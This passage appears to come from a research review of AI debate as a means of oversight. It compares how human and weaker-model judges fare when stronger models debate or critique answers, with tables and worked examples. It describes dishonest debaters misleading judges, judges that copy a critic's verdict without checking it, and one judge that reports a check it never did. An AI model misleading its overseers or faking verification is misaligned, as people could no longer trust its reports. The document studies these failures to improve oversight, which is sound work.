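Carro and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because their judges chose between the same two statements before and after each debate. The 100 pairs of statements cover scientific and technical subjects such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and gave up because the flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

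The first row of the table gives the main result for human judges. The second row adds two other groups of people, who read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with other judges. The counts of corrected and spoiled answers are calculated from published percentages, which are unavailable for the open models when they judged without an assigned belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Δ (points) | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
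|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, main group | 41.30% | 57.61% | +16.3 | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| People, all three groups | 48.46% | 58.64% | +10.2 | 58 of 167 | 25 of 157 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | +5.6 | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | +3.0 | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | −0.5 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | −1.5 | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
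| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | −6.3 | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.20% | 58.60% | −9.6 | not given | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.40% | 62.80% | −11.6 | not given | not given |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.30% | 47.50% | −24.8 | not given | not given |

After correction for multiple tests, the gains for the main human group (p = 0.028) and GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044) are significant, as is Gemma's loss (p < 0.01). Claude Sonnet 4's loss is not quite significant (p = 0.068).

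The benefit may be smaller than the main human group's results suggest. Its members started below 50 percent, so guessing again would have raised their score by almost nine points, and a final score of 57.6 percent from 92 people is not clearly better than chance. But if they had been guessing again, they would have abandoned about half of their 38 right answers, and they abandoned only 4. Across all 324 people, the gain is smaller, at about 10 points, but the evidence for it is stronger, since 58 answers changed from wrong to right and only 25 from right to wrong.

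### Do weaker judges gain more?

Weaker judges did not consistently benefit more from debate. Human judges had the lowest baseline and the largest gain, but the pattern was reversed among the models. The five proprietary models started at 85 to 93 percent and on average neither gained nor lost. The three small open models started at 68 to 74 percent, so debate had more errors to correct, but they lost between 10 and 25 points.

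The baselines could account for part of this. With c as the share of wrong answers that debate corrects and s as the share of right answers that it spoils, Δ is zero when the baseline is

c / (c + s)

Debate helps below the break-even baseline and harms above it. This baseline is 69 percent for the 324 people, 63 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, and 97 percent for GPT-5.2.

This separates the effect of the baseline from how well each judge uses a debate. If people had started at 85 percent, and had still corrected the same share of their wrong answers and spoiled the same share of their right ones, they would have lost about 8 points, or about 4 with the main group's shares. Claude Sonnet 4 would have gained about 4 points from a baseline of 48 percent. Much of the contrast between people and Sonnet 4 therefore comes from their different baselines. The shares would not stay exactly the same,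 because a judge that already knows most of the answers has only its hardest errors left. People's wrong answers were often little more than guesses, and the main group's average starting confidence was only 58 out of 100.

A high baseline cannot explain the open models' losses. Judges starting at the open models' average baseline of 72 percent would have lost less than two points with the shares for all 324 people. These models seem to be worse at using debates, partly because they favour whichever argument comes first. Llama was right 83.3 percent of the time when the true statement's argument came first and 42.4 percent when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7 and 27.3 percent. Both models therefore chose the first argument about 70 percent of the time. Compared with answering directly, Llama was more accurate when the true side went first, while Gemma was less accurate in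 both orders.

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap is neither too small nor too large. On this view, Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters, while the open models are too weak to evaluate the arguments. GPT-5.2 does not fit this account easily. On its own, it answered almost the same share of questions correctly as Sonnet 4, and it is a newer and generally stronger model, so it should be even closer to Opus 4.5. Yet it gained 5.6 points with debate, while Sonnet 4 lost 6.3. Unlike Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 almost never abandoned a right answer, which would have been hard to predict from its baseline or its general ability.

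The human judges do not fit the account well either, since the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest. But people differ from small language models in more than ability. Human judges who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than the others, but the difference was not significant.

Fiddien's finding that Haiku judged better than Sonnet is thus weak evidence that weaker judges generally do better. These results support the narrower claim that a judge with a low baseline can gain a lot from debate, provided it can tell a good argument from a bad one.

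### The same judge with different beliefs

Carro and colleagues also varied what the judges believed about the general subject. They asked people whether, for example, supersonic aircraft exist, and kept a rough balance between those who were right and those who were wrong. Most models could already answer such questions correctly, so the researchers put a true or false general belief in the model's instructions. The model was supposed to judge from that belief, but to revise its judgment if the debate gave good enough reasons.

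| Judge | Accuracy with a true belief, before → after | Accuracy with a false belief, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| People (main group) | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% → 74.1% | 44.7% → 13.5% |

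Among people, debate helped those with a false belief most, though they still ended below 50 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o also improved, whether their assigned belief was true or false. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 instead moved further towards whichever belief the researchers had assigned. Qwen abandoned most of the right answers it had given despite its false belief.

GPT-5.2's results show that the capability gap alone determines little about the effect of debate. Its Δ was +5.6 points with no assigned belief, +13.1 with a true one and −11.1 with a false one, although the model and the debates were the same. A low baseline did not guarantee a gain either, since GPT-5.2 got 83 percent of answers wrong at baseline with a false belief and its Δ was still negative.

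Assigning a model a false belief imperfectly simulates a real mistake. A model told to believe that supersonic aircraft do not exist probably still has the correct information, and it may refuse to change its answer because it is following its instructions. People who held a false belief had no such instruction. The models' losses with false beliefs may therefore reflect how they handle conflicting instructions more than how a less knowledgeable judge would respond to debate.

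### Capability and conflict together

None of these three studies varied the number of conflicting rules. Fiddien's project used different debaters and judges at two levels of conflict, but she reported the effect of conflict for only two judges of one set of debates. From low to high conflict, Δ rose by 10.8 points more for Haiku than for Sonnet, which would suggest that conflict makes debate more useful mainly for weaker judges. But there were so few problems that a 95 percent interval for that difference runs from roughly −12 to +33 points, even if every verdict is independent.

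Conflict can change the capability gap even when the models stay the same, so a larger experiment would have to account for this. Deveci and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B solved 95.7 percent of low-conflict BoardgameQA problems and 91.5 percent of high-conflict ones. If it judged debaters that solved 99 percent at both levels, the accuracy gap would grow from 3.3 to 7.5 points, while the gap in benchmark scores or Arena ratings would not change. An increase in Δ could then come from the conflicts themselves or from the judge being further behind the debaters.

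To separate these, an experimenter could run several judges and several debater models at every level of conflict, and measure how well each solves the same puzzles alone. The experimenter could then compare a weaker judge on low-conflict puzzles with a stronger one on high-conflict puzzles, where both are right 70 percent of the time alone. This would remove the difference in baselines. Running the same two judges on puzzles without conflict would help show how much of the remaining difference comes from the judges rather than the conflicts.

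## When a critic helps the judge check an answer

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenter assigned the right answer to one debater. When models choose their own answers, both can be wrong, and a good judge has to reject both. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako published a test that allowed for this, using programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge could accept both solutions or neither, whereas the judges in Fiddien's trial had to pick one of two wrong answers and so scored 0 percent.

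Elasky and Nakasako had GPT-5-mini debate with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debate with Qwen3-4B as judge. In one format, two models each wrote a solution and argued about both. In another, one model wrote a solution and a critic discussed it. Each format had a matching consultancy, in which the models that wrote the solutions defended them without any exchange. Elasky and Nakasako ran the debates and consultancies with ordinary speeches and again with the best of four speeches, which makes 16 conditions. Compared with consultancy, debate lowered the judge's accuracy in 11 conditions, made no difference in 4 and raised it in 1.

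### When both debaters are wrong

In nearly every condition, judges that saw only the solutions did at least as well as judges that also read the arguments. When there were two solutions, reading a debate changed 21 percent of the verdicts, and 76 percent of those changes were from right to wrong. Out of every 100 verdicts, about 16 became wrong and 5 became right, so accuracy fell by about 11 points. Reading a consultancy changed only 4.6 percent of the verdicts.

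Most of the drop in accuracy came from debates in which both solutions were wrong. In programming debates between two copies of GPT-5-mini, the judge was right in 11 percent of such cases, compared with 62 percent after consultancy.

Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list. Alice's program fails if all the numbers are negative, and Bob's fails if the list is empty. Each debater points out the other's bug and confidently denies their own. Both programs can be wrong, so Alice's proof that Bob's is wrong is no evidence about hers. It would prove hers right if exactly one program had to be right. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge sees two debaters answering each other's objections and concludes that one of them must be right. Consultancy has no such contest, so the judge stays more sceptical.

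In their results, the judge seems to have often accepted both solutions. It accepted 90 percent of wrong solutions after these debates, 39 percent after consultancy and 30 percent when it saw only the solutions. If it had accepted exactly one solution in each debate, it would have accepted half the wrong solutions in debates where both were wrong. Elasky and Nakasako also mention preliminary signs of a bias towards calling both solutions correct.

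Anthropic (2023) described a design in which a debate could end undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing case. That option is useful only if the judge uses it, and GPT-5-nano rarely rejected both solutions even though it could.

Three months later, Elasky and colleagues attributed the 90 percent figure to faulty tests and unclear instructions in the programming dataset. One task was to produce a series of dates from 1 to 10 January, including both end dates. That is ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten and the judge accepted them, so the test marked two reasonable programs and a reasonable verdict as wrong. An automated review found at least one flaw in 646 of the 1,140 original tasks.

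Faulty tests can't fully explain debate's 11 losses to consultancy, because at least 3 were on ARC-AGI, where every puzzle has an exact target grid. Consultancy was also scored with the same tests, so debate must have made the judge more willing to accept solutions that failed them, whether or not those solutions were correct.

### A proposer and a critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal then dropped debates between two solutions, because proposers rewarded only for their own solution have little reason to engage with the other one. Instead, a critic assesses one proposer's solution, the critic and proposer write two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is right.

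They used 976 competition programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. The judge saw each problem and its proposed solution in four versions: with no arguments, with the proposer's defence (consultancy), with the critic's opening assessment, and with the full debate.

The critic may agree with the proposer, and did so 67.5 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the models, so in most cases nobody argued for an opposing answer. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study with human debaters, said this sounded more like a "scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agree that it isn't adversarial. Their results show whether a second opinion helps a judge, which is a narrower question than whether opposition helps.

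### Scoring the judge with macro-F1

The larger Qwen model's programs were right 73.7 percent of the time, so plain accuracy would again flatter a judge that accepts almost everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1. They first calculate a score for each of the two verdicts, "right" and "wrong":

F1 = 2 × (times the judge gave the verdict correctly) / (times it gave the verdict + times it should have)

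Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The table applies their error rates for one pair of models to 1,000 solutions, of which 737 are right.

| | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 702 | 703 |
| Right solutions rejected | 35 | 34 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 160 | 87 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 103 | 176 |
| F1 for "right" | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| F1 for "wrong" | 0.51 | 0.74 |
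| Macro-F1 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 87.9% |

After consultancy, for example, the judge gave the verdict "wrong" 138 times and was correct in 103 of them. It should have given that verdict 263 times. Its F1 score for "wrong" verdicts is therefore 2 × 103 / (138 + 263), or 0.51. A judge that accepted every answer would have a macro-F1 of only 0.42.

Macro-F1 rose by about 14 points here and accuracy by 7. Macro-F1 rose more because it gives the rarer verdict as much weight as the common one. Michael worried that macro-F1 could favour debate unfairly, since it rewards a more even split of verdicts and consultancy pushes judges towards accepting. Elasky and colleagues replied that two judges who guessed at random, but accepted answers as often as the real judges did, would differ by only about one point in macro-F1. Accuracy also improved significantly for all three pairs of models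 that gained in macro-F1.

### The five pairings

In each pairing, one model acts as both proposer and critic. The last column is the closest available figure to Δ. It compares accuracy after the full debate with accuracy when the judge sees only the solution, though the solution already gives the judge a stronger model's answer.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solved alone, debater / judge | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy | Accuracy gain over solution only |
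|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | +9.6 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | +15.9 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | +17.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | −0.2 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | +2.7 |

The macro-F1 gains are statistically significant in the first three rows but not in the last two. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain in the first row falls to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure.

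The gap in solving ability doesn't predict which judges benefit from a critic. The gap is 8.5 points for the larger Qwen pair and 8.7 for gpt-oss, but only the Qwen judge improved. Judging a solution is also a different skill from finding one. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 percent of the puzzles but correctly judged 75.8 percent of the proposed solutions without seeing any arguments.

Debate helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. In the three pairings that gained from debate, the share of all problems on which the judge accepted a wrong solution was 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower than under consultancy. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge accepted 61 percent of wrong solutions under consultancy and 33 percent under debate. The share of problems on which the judge rejected a right solution changed by less than three percentage points.

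On the grid puzzles, some of this fall only undid harm from consultancy. When Opus 4.6 defended its solutions, Opus 4.5's wrong rejections fell from 21.0 to 2.5 percent of all problems, but its wrong acceptances rose from 16.0 to 27.7 percent. Adding the critic cut wrong acceptances to 18.5 percent without bringing back the wrong rejections.

On the mathematics problems that the team added in June 2026, the measured benefit of debate depended heavily on the baseline. Debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points of macro-F1 for the larger Qwen pair and 6.4 points for gpt-oss. Compared with seeing only the solution, debate raised the larger Qwen judge's score by 4.9 points but lowered gpt-oss-20B's by 0.4 and Qwen3-4B's by 5.0. Debate's advantage over consultancy for gpt-oss came from consultancy lowering the judge's score.

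### The critic's advantage over the judge

Elasky and colleagues propose that for a critic to help, it must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The next table compares the critic and the judge on the first requirement. All scores are macro-F1 on a scale of 100, and the critic's are calculated from its published error rates.

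| Debater / judge | Judge, solution only | Critic | Critic's advantage | Judge, full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 85.6 | +19.5 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 89.8 | +17.9 | 90.6 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 74.1 | +12.0 | 77.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 73.1 | −5.8 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 73.5 | +0.6 | 73.9 |

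Debate helped when the critic had a large advantage and had no effect when the critic had no advantage. A more obvious measure is how much better the debater is at checking solutions than at producing them. The debater was better at checking in all five pairings, so this measure doesn't distinguish the pairings where debate helped from those where it didn't.

The team also gave the larger Qwen pair's transcripts to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, which is the same model as the critic. With the solution only, its macro-F1 was 80.1, compared with 66.1 for the weaker judge. After a debate, the two judges scored almost the same, 83.7 and 83.3. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points with the weaker judge to 3.3 with the stronger one. Because only the judge changed, this is good evidence that debate's lead depends on the critic's advantage over the judge.

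Changing the prompt had a similar effect. The original prompt included instructions to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example independently. Removing these and two related instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's score by 8.2 points after consultancy and by 1.4 points after debate. About half of debate's original gain over consultancy therefore came from a prompt that made the judge worse at evaluating consultancy.

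Adding a second consultant with its own solution made no significant difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points. The benefit of adding a critic therefore doesn't come only from using more computation.

### Checking or summarising

To see how judges reached their verdicts, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts and fill in a questionnaire on points such as whether the judge had worked through the problem itself or only repeated what the debaters said. The table shows how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

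| Judge | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

One programming problem asks whether a tree with n nodes can have subtree sizes that add up to s. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, because the whole tree counts as 3 and each of the two leaves as 1. The proposer's program rejected totals below n, so it wrongly allowed 3 and 4. Without the critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, retraced the examples from the problem and one easy case, then accepted the program. After the critic explained the minimum, the judge tried three nodes with a total of 3, an input that neither debater had tested, and found the error.

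In another case, a critic correctly warned the judge, gpt-oss-20B, that a program would fail when the input was 0. The program prints 4 instead of 1. The judge wrote a table in which the program has a special case for 0 and prints 1, but the program has no such special case. The judge then accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99. It had the information it needed, and its table resembled a check, but it never worked through the code with that input.

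No human has verified Claude's labels, though a drop from 82 to 31 percent is too large to come from small inconsistencies. A bigger problem is that the three pairings that gained meet both requirements and the two that didn't gain meet neither, so the experiment can't show whether checking matters on its own. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a law and that general ability could explain some of the pattern.

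Their later post casts more doubt on the checking requirement. Qwen3.5-35B classified 87.5 percent of cases correctly when the critic was right and 46.6 percent when the critic was wrong. Problems that mislead a good critic are probably harder, which would explain part of the drop. Even so, the researchers conclude that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's view, despite instructions to check the solution for itself. Consistent with this, the three judges whose scores improved ended within about three points of their critics.

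A judge that copies a good critic gets good results, but offers no protection against a dishonest one. To separate copying from checking, an experimenter could pair a strong critic with a judge known to summarise rather than check. If that judge's accuracy improved as much as the other judges' did, checking would be unnecessary when the critic is honest. Every pairing also used models from the same family, which may share blind spots. Elasky and colleagues say they plan to test mixed families.

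A judge that checks only a little can also do worse than one that doesn't check at all. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, judges read debates about fictional countries. They couldn't see the countries' descriptions, but they could ask another model whether the descriptions supported particular statements. A judge as large as the debaters sided with the dishonest one in 1.9 percent of debates when it could ask no questions, 9.4 percent when it could ask two, and 0 percent when it could ask twenty, though only 39 debates allowed twenty. Its errors often came from the other model's wrong answers. A smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater.

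### One critique instead of several rounds

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening assessment. In the three pairings that improved, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94 to 99 percent of the time. With the opening alone, the scores were 84.6 for the larger Qwen pair, 89.6 for Gemini and 76.1 for Opus, all within about one point of the full debate. Running only the opening costs between a quarter and a half as much as running the full debate.

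After the later speeches, Qwen3-4B switched from rejecting to accepting 104 times and from accepting to rejecting 28 times across 988 problems, but its error rate hardly changed.

These results fit Kenton and colleagues' finding that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. But the critic here reads the full solution before assessing it, so even the short version contains an argument and a reply. The experiment also measures only verdicts, so later speeches could still help in training, as the proposer's reply did when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues weakened the judge.

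### What this would predict for contradictory rules

Neither study used puzzles with contradictory rules and stated preferences, so what follows is inference. If a critic's usefulness depends mostly on how much more accurate it is than the judge, more conflict should make the critic more useful only when it lowers the judge's accuracy more than the critic's. Suppose a judge correctly assesses 85 percent of proposed answers at low conflict and 70 percent at high conflict (invented figures). If the critic's accuracy falls only from 90 to 85 percent, its advantage grows from 5 points to 15. If it falls to 72 percent, the advantage shrinks to 2 points, and the critic can add almost nothing even though the judge makes more errors.

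Checking by the judge should also matter more as conflict rises, because a critic has more ways to make a misleading objection. In the liger problem, for example, a judge that only repeated a critic's point that rule 3 has priority would reject a right answer, as Sonnet did.

Critics objected to correct solutions on 0.8 to 1.7 percent of the grid puzzles and 3.0 to 10.7 percent of the programming problems. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does can easily seem plausible to a judge that isn't running it, whereas a false rule for a grid clashes with the examples. In the puzzles of *AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning*, an objection that quotes a real but inapplicable rule is closer to the programming case, because the judge has to trace the rule's conditions to see what is wrong.

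One critique may be enough if the proposer's answer includes the full derivation, which in the museum puzzle would mean citing the court's ban from the start. Otherwise, the judge still needs the proposer's reply.

An experimenter could test these predictions with little effort before running full debates. At each conflict level, the judge and the critic would separately assess the same proposed answers, some of them wrong. If the critic is no more accurate than the judge, it should help the judge little or not at all at that level. The experimenter could then keep the critic's accuracy the same across levels to test whether extra conflict also makes judges more likely to accept a bad objection.
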